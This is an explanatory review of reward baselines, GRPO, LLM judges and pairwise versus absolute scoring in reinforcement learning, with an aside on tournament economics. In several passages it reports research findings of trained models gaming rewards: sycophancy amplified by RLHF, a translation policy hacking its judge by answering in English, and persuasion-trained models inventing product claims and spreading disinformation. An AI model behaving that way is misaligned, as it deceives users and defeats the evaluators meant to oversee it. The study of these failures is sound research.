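Let R be a response's reward and ∇log π(y) the direction in which the parameters have to move to make response y more likely. The basic update is R × ∇log π(y), averaged over the sampled responses. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the expected update by −b times the average of ∇log π(y). As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows in one line, that average is zero:

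Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so no update can raise them all. A reward that is the same for every response therefore has no effect on average and only adds noise.

To see how much noise a judge's leniency can add, suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, and the lenient judge scores them 11 and 10. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the good answer, ∇log π is 0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. One sampled response moves the parameter by either +5.5 or −5. The average is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 5.25.

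Subtracting the true average score of 10.5 turns both updates into +0.25. A bad answer now has a negative reward, so training makes it less likely and the good answer more likely. If the developer estimates the baseline from seven other responses, the average update is still +0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the response it applies to. The average reward of the other responses satisfies this, but GRPO's average includes the response itself. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that this is harmless in a version of GRPO that only subtracts the average. With G responses, including the response itself multiplies the whole update by (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 in a group of eight, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

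*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a kind of average over small subsets of a sample. For the version that subtracts the average of the other responses, the update is the average over all pairs of

½ (R_i − R_j) × (∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)).

Written this way, the group baseline is a set of pairwise comparisons in which the size of each difference matters. If a judge adds 2 points to every response's score, the differences stay the same.

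Ranking also removes those 2 points, but it replaces each difference R_i − R_j with a fixed amount for a win or a loss, which changes what the policy learns. Suppose one style of answer always scores 6, while another scores 7 60 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4.6. If the policy uses each style half the time, the group baseline averages 5.3. The first style scores 0.7 above that, so training on reward differences makes it more common. But the second style beats the first 60 percent of the time, so training on win rates makes the second more common instead.

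In return, ranking filters out more kinds of judge error than subtraction does. A judge who scores every answer to one prompt between 7 and 8, but uses the whole scale for another prompt, distorts the margins between scores without changing the order of the answers. Subtraction cannot correct this distortion. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can correct it but also changes the objective.

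*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides a test of the claim that the baseline does not affect the average update, because it replaced the group average in GRPO with a constant. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, so the model learned only from its correct answers when the baseline was 0, and only from its mistakes when it was 1. On science questions, with training sets of 8 and 1,024 examples, both versions performed about as well as standard GRPO. The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about how much a baseline helps when a judge gives the rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 are always close to a constant between them, and an automatic check for correctness doesn't vary in strictness as a judge can.

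The group average is also not always the best baseline. Developers often reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy and weight each by w, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the baseline that minimizes the variance of the training objective in this case. It is the average of Rw² divided by the average of w², where R is a response's reward. This equals the average reward when the weights are unrelated to the rewards, but they are often related because training has been making high-reward responses more likely.

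### How much of a judge's error is shared?

Researchers in educational testing have long separated the two kinds of noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the responses, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all their scores together. Comparing responses removes these shared shifts but leaves the relative error.

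*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from several providers score the same call transcripts for qualities such as integrity. Constant differences in leniency between the models accounted for 33.4 percent of the variance in scores, and disagreements about particular transcripts accounted for another 32.2 percent. Having a single model score both sides of a comparison would remove the differences in leniency, which are about half of the total disagreement. A developer who already uses one judge throughout has no such differences to remove, and needs to know how the judge's errors vary from prompt to prompt.

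Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, has the most useful data on this. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a 0–100 scale, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores. Some prompts get better answers than others, so this figure doesn't measure the judge's error. The corresponding figure for the reference scores was similar, at 81 percent.

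But the published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the judge's error is shared by responses to the same prompt. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall and 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. If we take the reference scores as correct and count as error whatever a linear fit on them leaves unexplained, about 68 percent of the error variance lies between prompts. An average over four responses still includes some noise from individual responses, and correcting for this could lower the shared part to about 58 percent.

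Both figures are above one half, so by the variance rule, comparing reduces noise. The difference between two responses would have 64% to 84% of the error variance of a single score. With a group baseline, the difference between one response and the average of seven others would have 37% to 48%. These numbers come from one judge and depend on how good the reference scores are. Most of the responses also came from different models or instructions, whereas training compares samples from one policy.

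The signal can still be weak after comparing removes the shared error. When Landesberg used the judge's scores to pick the best of the four responses, he got only 21 percent of the possible improvement over picking at random. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied.

Comparing two scores adds noise when the judge's errors are random and independent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same scoring 50 times for 29 questions and two judges. Of the total variance, 44.7 percent came from a judge giving different scores to the same response, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. This noise is independent between responses that the judge scores separately, so the difference between two scores has a larger standard deviation, about 0.85 points. If one response is truly half a point better and the noise is normal, it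 will get the higher score about 72 percent of the time. Averaging four scores for each response would raise this to 88 percent.

A judge who sees both responses at once can look directly for what distinguishes them, which is not possible when two separate scores are subtracted. Landesberg found that, on 7,000 pairs, showing both responses together reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate both percentages, and the advantage did not hold in every stricter test with four responses.

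A joint comparison can also introduce an error that separate scores don't have, but it can make judging more reliable too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) split 350,000 judgments of AI systems into their sources of variance. With separate scores, some of the variance came from particular judges favoring particular systems, and adding questions could not reduce it. On one benchmark, this limited a single judge's reliability to 0.60, where 1 means that all remaining differences in average scores are real. With a panel of only current judges, the limit was 0.80. In a smaller test with 11 systems, pairwise judging raised the limit to 0.986.

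The variance rule doesn't fully explain this improvement. A judge's fondness for one system is not common noise, so comparing that system with another should not remove it. Perhaps much of the apparent favoritism came from judges using the scale differently, which a choice between two answers avoids. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first. This bias favors one system over the other, so it does not cancel within a comparison. Developers can cancel it by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

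The individual noise that remains does the most damage when the responses are nearly equal in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates a judge's error from how much its scores change when an input is reworded without changing its meaning. It concludes that this error harms GRPO when it is large compared with the true differences within a group. If eight responses are equally good, every difference in their scores is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as a real difference in quality on another prompt.

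## What can a comparison between two responses not detect?

Comparing two responses cancels out the judge's harshness, but it also cancels out any fault the responses share, and it does not record how good either one was. A judge's preference for long or confident answers still affects the result whenever the responses differ in length or tone.

### Faults that every response shares

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and all eight responses in a group agree. The judge scores them between 5 and 8 for clarity, then takes 3 points off each for endorsing a mistake. The scores now run from 2 to 5, but the ranking and each score's distance from the group's average are the same as if the judge had missed the mistake. Training therefore makes the clearest of the eight wrong answers more likely.

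Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this kind of sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can change how the learned reward treats agreement relative to correction. If a share p of the policy's responses agree with the user, the effect of training on that share scales with p(1 − p), which is zero when all of them agree. If training triples the odds of a correction, a policy that agreed half the time will then agree 25 percent of the time. One that agreed 99 percent of the time will still agree about 97 percent of the time, and one that always agreed will not change.

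When corrections are rare, most groups don't contain one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of responses earn a 1, then a share p^G + (1 − p)^G of groups of G responses have equal rewards and produce no update. In groups of eight, that is 43 percent of groups at p = 0.9 and 92 percent at p = 0.99. The percentages are the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.01, when the policy is usually wrong.

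Even when a group contains both agreeing and correcting responses, an update can still move the model in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Where the reward favors agreement, training also makes corrections rarer, so a better judge introduced later would have fewer of them to compare with agreeing responses.

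*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that, with an error-free judge and a finite set of responses, the expected update from comparisons is zero if and only if every response the policy can still produce has the same reward. Training can therefore settle on a policy whose answers are all equally bad.

### An average that stays at one half

A policy compared with itself wins half the time, so its win rate doesn't show whether it has improved or declined. Suppose a response that is 10 points better on some quality scale has a 73 percent chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model with 10 points to the unit. Whether a policy rises from 60 to 75 during training or falls from 60 to 45, it still wins 50 percent of the time against its own samples. Against a saved copy of the starting model, the improved policy would win 82 percent of the time and the worsened one 18 percent.

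In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write long research reports. In one version of their method, a judge ran knockout tournaments among eight attempts at the same question. Each knockout awards four points in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, so the total is always seven, however good the attempts are. The researchers warn that the reward curve does not reliably show whether training has converged, and they used a separate benchmark instead.

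With four knockouts per question, the model's benchmark score rose from 46.3 after one pass through the training data to 55.0 after two. With three knockouts, it fell from 52.3 to 47.8. The points awarded per question stayed at 28 in the improving run and 21 in the declining one. (The benchmark used the same model as a judge that training had used, so even this was not a fully independent measurement.)

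Reward models have a milder version of the problem. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted win unchanged, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. But the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so a rising average does at least show that the policy's responses score better than its earlier ones.

Comparing each version of a policy with the one before it doesn't fully solve the problem either, because preferences can form cycles. A policy could beat its predecessor at every step and still end up where it started. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 10.8 percent of samples, a small Llama model used as the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. The rate was 7.6 percent with a larger model.

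### Biases that favor one response

Unlike the random errors in the variance rule, a judge's consistent preference for a confident tone does not average out over many comparisons. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so A should win 55 percent of the time. If the judge adds 0.5 to B for sounding confident, A wins only 43 percent of the time. Repeating the comparison makes this worse, since A would win a majority of 101 independent judgments only about one time in 15. This kind of bias mostly changes the result when the two responses are close in quality. If A were better by 2, the same bias would reduce its chance of winning only from 88 to 82 percent.

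Tripathi and colleagues tested whether comparisons are more open to such biases than separate scores. They took pairs of chatbot answers, recorded which one a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. They then asked the judge again. These are the average shares of verdicts that flipped, across four open models from the Llama and Qwen families:

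| Change to the losing answer | Judge compares both answers | Judge scores each answer separately |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A second test suggests why. The researchers wrote pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and asked the judges to consider only the formatting. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although a tie was allowed. A judge who looks for a difference between two equally good answers will tend to find one in the style. The same sensitivity to differences helped Landesberg's judge separate responses of different quality when it saw them together.

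The study partly rules out another explanation, that separate scores resist bias simply because they are too coarse to register small differences. When one answer followed all the instructions and the other broke some, separate scoring still identified the better answer after the worse one was made more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of its three instructions.

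However, the chatbot answers in the table had no objectively correct ranking, and some people may reasonably prefer an answer that sounds confident. The judges also did not reason before giving their verdicts, unlike the judge in NVIDIA's recipe. Biases also vary between judges. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions, the judge chose the longer response in 60 of 120 accepted comparisons.

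### A model that judged its own moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows how these problems can combine in training. The three Google DeepMind researchers hoped to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties in a dilemma. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, to make 780 prompts.

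For each prompt, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If reversing the order reversed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into scores using a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, subtracted a penalty for length, and compared each score with the average of the other seven. The judge and the policy shared parameters, so every update changed both.

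They tested the model before and after training on problems it had not seen:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that avoided a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sycophancy: siding with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
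| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. The reward favored words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other stylistic feature measured.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt, but they have not tested this explanation. The training setup may also have contributed. All eight arguments started from the same assigned framework and the same account of the dilemma, so the model had little opportunity to win a comparison by questioning either.

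The length penalty failed to detect lengthening shared by all the answers in a group, because it measured each answer's length relative to the others, in standard deviations. If answers average 780 words with a standard deviation of 100, an answer of 880 words gets a penalty of one unit. If every answer then grows by 298 words, that answer reaches 1,178 words and gets the same penalty. The average length did grow from 780 to 1,078 words, even though the reward after the penalty slightly favored shorter answers within each group.

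After training, the model changed its verdict with the order of presentation on 38.5 percent of pairs of arguments written by people, up from 29.9 percent before. On pairs where its verdict was stable both before and after training, it agreed with human raters about as often as before, 82 percent of the time. Before training, its stable verdicts matched the human preference 93 percent of the time when that preference was strongest, but only 55 percent of the time when people barely preferred one argument.

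The study used one small model and trained each version once. The same pattern appeared in two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning. But every version learned from comparisons it judged itself, so the results cannot show whether separate scores or an outside judge would have done better. The drop in accuracy on fables is modest, and its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points does not account for variation between training runs.

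### Messages that win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personas, and each chose one of the messages without seeing the source material, so they could not check either message against it. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose and discarded the other.

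They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each message against its source for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
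| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, raised disinformation in Qwen's posts further, to 4.79 percent. A model trained this way also wrote a pitch praising a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. That detail makes the product sound better, and someone who sees only two pitches cannot tell that it is invented.

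The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised deception by 5.7 percent. The base rates are also low. Qwen's 57 percent increase in misleading pitches amounts to about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9, and it came with almost no gain in win rate, so deception can't have won many comparisons there. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

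The gains in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalize fabrications. Their experiment is better evidence about uninformed judges than about comparisons, because people who rated each description separately would probably also have liked the one with the fabricated claim about silicone.

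### Bringing back an absolute standard

Absolute scores have some of the same faults. Deducting the same amount from every response for flattery doesn't change the expected update, even without a baseline. Scores can also be too coarse to separate responses that differ. In *ConRub-Med*, all eight medical answers in some groups received identical scores, so those groups would have produced no update under GRPO. Comparing the answers in pairs provided a training signal in 26, 27 and 37 of these groups in three successive passes through the data. Yang and colleagues add that absolute scores for long reports are hard to calibrate and tend to bunch together as the policy learns to satisfy the easy criteria.

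Another way to break ties is to add a second reward. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) rewards varied reasoning as well as correct answers, so a group whose answers are all right or all wrong still produces an update. But that update favors variety and contains no information about which answer is right. It can help with a fault that all the responses share only if more varied reasoning happens to produce a response without that fault.

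Comparisons can detect changes in the overall level of quality if the reference responses are fixed. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each new response with a small set written by a reference policy that doesn't change during training, and bases the reward on how many it beats. In the main experiments, this worked about as well as comparing the policy's own samples with one another, or slightly better. With the larger judge and eight votes per comparison, the model trained with fixed references scored 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and the model trained by comparing its own samples scored 40.0. Eight or 16 references were enough for most of the benefit, and 256 were no better or slightly worse.

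Developers can use references to detect a problem that the policy update may not correct. Suppose all eight references correct the user's mistake, but every new response repeats it and beats only two of them. A developer can see from the low average that something is wrong. But GRPO subtracts the group's average of 2 from each reward of 2, so the policy does not change.

Replacing the group's average with a constant baseline can harm training, even though in theory it cannot change the expected update. In *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), using 0.5 as the baseline for GRPO made training unstable and substantially lowered performance on mathematics. The constant baselines in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* did not cause these problems on science questions.

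To correct a fault that both responses share, training needs an example without it, which can come from a source other than the current model. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, SPIN, that uses reference answers from a dataset as the preferred responses and the current model's own as the rejected ones. If the reference answer corrects the user, the pair favors correction even if the model never does so itself. The paper's own method builds pairs from past and future versions of the model. The resulting model scored 20.48 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.00 after a round of training in which both responses came from the current model. But different versions of a model may well share the same fault.

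Developers can also settle some questions without comparing responses. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains agents to fix software and first uses automated tests to determine whether each attempt works. The policy then compares attempts only with others that had the same outcome. It ranks failed attempts by their progress toward a solution, and successful ones by qualities such as efficiency and whether the agent verified the result. A limit on how much these rankings can adjust the reward keeps every successful attempt above every failed one, however persuasive the failed one is.

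Where no such test exists, a separate penalty can target a known fault. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, and if every response agrees with the user, it lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change how they compare. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

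## Do comparisons train better models than absolute scores, and how should the contest be arranged?

In direct tests, comparisons have usually trained better models than absolute scores. But when researchers kept the same judge and changed only how they used its scores, the gain was about one point out of 100. The tests with larger gains also used new judges or extra information, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from comparing.

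Four studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence. *From Absolute to Relative* includes a test on writing. In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues trained a translation model, and in *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an agent to plan trips. In *Tournament-GRPO*, a different team, also Yang and colleagues, trained a model to write research reports.

| Task | Model trained | Judge for the comparisons | Responses per prompt | Absolute scores | Comparisons |
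|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Qwen3-1.7B | URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 8 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Translation from English | Qwen2.5-7B | A 7-billion-parameter model that reads all the candidates | 4 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| Travel planning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Max | 16 | 17.2 | 41.8 |
| Research reports | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 50.7 | 55.1 |

The travel figures are win rates against plans by strong commercial models, and the others are judges' scores out of 100. Where a study tried several absolute methods, the table shows the result for the best one.

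### Turning scores into ranks

The writing test in *From Absolute to Relative* is the cleanest of the four, because both versions used the same reward model. One version of GRPO used the reward model's raw scores. The other sorted each group of eight responses by score and gave them evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, which raised the result from 73.1 to 74.7. With a second reward model, sorting raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6. These gains are small, but training on raw scores had added only about two points to the 70.9 reached by fine-tuning alone.

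The paper also introduces a judge that reads four responses at once and ranks them. Training with it raised the writing score to 81.3, far more than sorting had. But this judge was also trained on different data than the two reward models were, so the result does not show that reading responses together caused the improvement.

For mathematics problems, which have answer keys, the method adds a bonus for rank to the usual reward for a correct answer, so groups of responses that are all right or all wrong still produce an update. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 54.1 to 54.5 with four responses per prompt and from 54.3 to 55.3 with eight. With 16 responses, both versions scored 55.4, probably because larger groups are less often all right or all wrong.

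Most of the gain in mathematics may come from something other than the ranking. The average over four benchmarks was 36.3 without ranks, 38.0 with the ranking judge, and 37.5 when the researchers shuffled the order among equally correct answers. A safeguard in the method that stops training from discouraging correct answers may explain this. If the shuffled version kept it, then in a group of eight correct answers even a random order would make some of them more likely and hardly any less likely, much as an absolute reward for correctness would.

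### Judges that see the alternatives

In *GRRM*, Yang and colleagues tested judges before using one for training. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess up to four translations of the same text and counted how many pairs it put in the right order. It got 56 percent right when it scored each translation alone and 70 percent when it read them together. On difficult texts with idioms, slang and technical terms, where the correct choice was an expert's translation over a small model's, its accuracy rose from 51 to 89 percent. Part of the improvement probably came from fewer ties, which counted as errors if one translation was better. When Gemini scored translations alone, it gave the top score to between 28 and 64 percent of them, depending on the dataset.

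They then trained the same translation model with several different rewards. A model that had no part in the training, gpt-oss-120b, scored the resulting translations from English into seven languages:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 65.7 |
| Judge that scores each translation alone | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 64.9 |
| BLEURT, a metric that checks each translation against a human one | 82.0 |
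| Judge that ranks the whole group | 83.9 |

The score of 8.2 reflects reward hacking. The policy learned to answer in English whatever the target language was, and the judge kept rewarding it. A judge that evaluates all four translations together can detect this as long as one of them is in the right language. But BLEURT, which scores each translation separately, did almost as well as the group judge, so an absolute score can work if it is hard to exploit. The group judge's lead over BLEURT was larger on the difficult texts, where it was 2.5 to 4 points.

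Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect absolute scores to fail late in training. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike. Eventually the judge's errors outweigh the real differences between responses, and GRPO magnifies those errors. In one group they examined, repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses.

ArenaRL's lead of almost 25 points in travel planning, the largest in the table, can't be attributed to comparison alone. The judge that compared responses also read the agent's reasoning and its use of tools such as map searches, while the judge that gave absolute scores read only the final answer. GRPO with absolute scores ended at 16.4, the score it started with, which suggests a weak baseline. On writing tasks ArenaRL led by less, 80.3 to 73.6. Qwen3-Max, the judge in training, was also one of the two judges in the travel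 evaluation, although the evaluation's verdicts agreed with people's in 73.9 percent of cases.

### Ten tournaments with one run each

Yang and colleagues tried ten versions of Tournament-GRPO. In five of them, the judge ran knockouts in which one of every two reports advanced. In the other five, it read four reports at a time and kept two. The versions also differed in how many times the judge repeated the tournament for each question. After two passes through the training data, they scored as follows:

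| Number of repeats | One of two advances | Two of four advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.20 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 52.96 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 47.81 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 55.04 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 53.84 | 55.09 |

The best tournament scored 55.09, 4.38 points above the strongest baseline. That baseline was GDPO, a method that uses absolute scores, at 50.71. The paper reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that is the tournament's lead over a method that compares every pair of reports, which scored 50.57. Simpler ways of using absolute scores did much worse, between 32.1 and 41.2.

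More repeats should make the reward less noisy, yet three repeats did worst in both columns. Each number comes from a single training run, and much of the variation is probably chance. If so, it is unfair to compare the best of ten tournaments with single runs of the other methods. The ten tournaments average 51.8, only about one point above GDPO and the all-pairs method.

The main results also used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, for training and evaluation. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had a different model score the reports of four tournament versions after the first pass. All four still scored higher (38.6 to 43.1) than the all-pairs method (35.5) and the best absolute method (33.5). But the version with three repeats fell from first to third, and the one with four rose from third to first. This check supports tournaments in general but not any particular number of repeats.

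On a separate set of health questions, the differences were much smaller. The best tournament scored 52.5, the all-pairs method 51.7 and the best absolute method 50.6.

### Round robin or knockout

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of responses, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. A knockout tournament takes seven, but a strong response can be eliminated early if it meets a stronger one. With a random draw and an error-free judge, the second-best of eight responses reaches the final only 57 percent of the time.

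Zhang and colleagues compared five formats in groups of eight on the travel task. They made every comparison in both orders. The model scored 16.4 before reinforcement learning.

| Format | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every response against one opponent | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system: three rounds between responses with equal records | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination: a response leaves after two losses | 14 | 30.2 |
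| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout first compares one of the eight responses with each of the other seven, then uses the results to set up a bracket in which the strongest response meets the weakest and the best ones meet late. The seeded knockout nearly matched the round robin with half the comparisons. All five formats turned the final order into the same evenly spaced rewards, so they differed only in how accurately they ranked the responses.

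The differences between formats are uncertain, however. With 250 test questions, a win rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about three points, and the study reports no range across training runs. The table is consistent with the idea that more comparisons produce a better ranking, but it is weak evidence for choosing between formats such as double elimination and a seeded knockout.

Comparisons also take longer. In the Tournament-GRPO study, Yang and colleagues report that the first pass took 88.6 hours with a round robin and 59.7 hours with one knockout per question, but an average of 11.5 hours with absolute scores. All methods trained for the same number of steps. A developer with limited time could use absolute scores and train for several times as many steps. The study did not test this, and it might not help, because three of the five absolute methods barely improved or got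 worse in the second pass.

The number of responses seems to matter more than the format. ArenaRL scored 20.8 with two responses per prompt, 32.5 with eight and 41.8 with 16. Part of the gain may come from the extra data, because the runs with eight and 16 responses used the same number of prompts per step. List and colleagues found that a larger field can raise or lower effort, but their finding concerns contestants who know the odds, so it is weak evidence about an algorithm that benefits from more responses to learn from.

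### Unequal contestants

In a contest between people of unequal ability, both try less, because a little extra effort rarely changes who wins. Take the standard example with a prize spread of 3.54, and suppose that talent alone gives one worker a head start of t units of output. Each worker's effort is then 3.54 × g(t), where g is the density of the difference in luck:

| Head start | Favorite's chance of winning | Effort by each worker |
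|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.11 |

Sorting workers into separate contests by ability is one remedy, but Lazear and Rosen found that workers won't sort themselves, because the less able try to enter firms meant for the more able. Suppose the head start is 1 and each group has its own contest. Prizes then average 2 in the stronger group and 1 in the weaker. A weaker worker who enters the stronger group's contest wins about 16 percent of the time, but can expect 0.62 after the cost of effort, compared with 0.50 in the weaker group's contest.

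Lazear and Rosen show that a firm that knows everyone's ability in advance can use handicaps to let all workers compete efficiently in one contest. In the example, deducting the whole head start from the abler worker's output makes the contest even and brings effort back to 1. But both workers then earn the same on average, so a competing firm could hire away the abler one, who produces more. A handicap of about 0.52 with a prize spread of 3.76 avoids this problem. Both workers still exert an effort of 1, and the abler one wins 63 percent of the time. On average, the abler worker earns 2 and the other earns 1, which is what each produces.

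Samples from one policy don't need sorting, because all have the same chance of being good before the policy writes them. But the policy may become much better than an outside opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in quality raises the chance of beating an equal opponent by 0.25 per unit, but the chance of beating an opponent three units worse by only 0.045. If each response beats the opponent 95 percent of the time, all eight responses in a group win in 66 percent of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

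Developers can keep the opponent from becoming too weak by choosing one that improves with the policy. In ArenaRL's single-opponent format, Zhang and colleagues used the response that the current policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, fixed references did about as well as the policy's own samples, so the policy may not have improved enough to make those references too weak. None of these studies tested a handicap for an opponent that had become too weak.

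An economist would match equal contestants so that both keep working, but ArenaRL's best knockout format pairs the strongest response with the weakest in the first round. This does no harm because the responses are complete before the judge draws up the bracket, so a mismatch can't reduce the effort put into them. In training, the purpose of pairing is to get an accurate ranking from few comparisons.

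The closest thing these methods have to a handicap is a length penalty, which offsets a judge's preference for long answers. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play characters in conversation. They multiplied each winning answer's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by the answer's own length, so if the shortest winner has 300 words, a 600-word winner gets half the reward. But the penalties stay the same if all winners double in length, which is the loophole that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues encountered.

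*From Absolute to Relative* instead applies the handicap to the ranking. It groups correct answers by length in steps of 2,048 tokens and ranks groups of shorter answers higher, so the judge's preference decides the order only within a group. Removing this rule increased the average length from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens and changed accuracy by 0.1 points. A handicap in Lazear and Rosen's sense would depend on how much the judge overvalues length, but both methods use a fixed formula.

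### How to divide the prizes

With more than two contestants, a firm also has to divide the prize money among the ranks. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) prove in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that if contestants are identical and risk-neutral and the total prize money is fixed, the firm gets the most effort by paying equal prizes to some number of top finishers and nothing to the rest.

How many contestants should win a prize depends on the tail of the luck distribution, as measured by its failure rate. The failure rate at a given amount of luck describes how many of the contestants with at least that much luck have barely more. If it rises with luck, the best results lie close together, so competition is fiercest at the top and the whole prize should go to the winner. If it falls, a few very lucky contestants finish so far ahead that the others cannot catch them through extra effort, so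 it is best to reward everyone except the person in last place.

Between these extremes, the best number of winners is intermediate. Drugov and Ryvkin give two examples with ten contestants. In one, three winners is best, and in the other, four and five are equally good. If good and bad luck are symmetric, fewer than half of the contestants should win.

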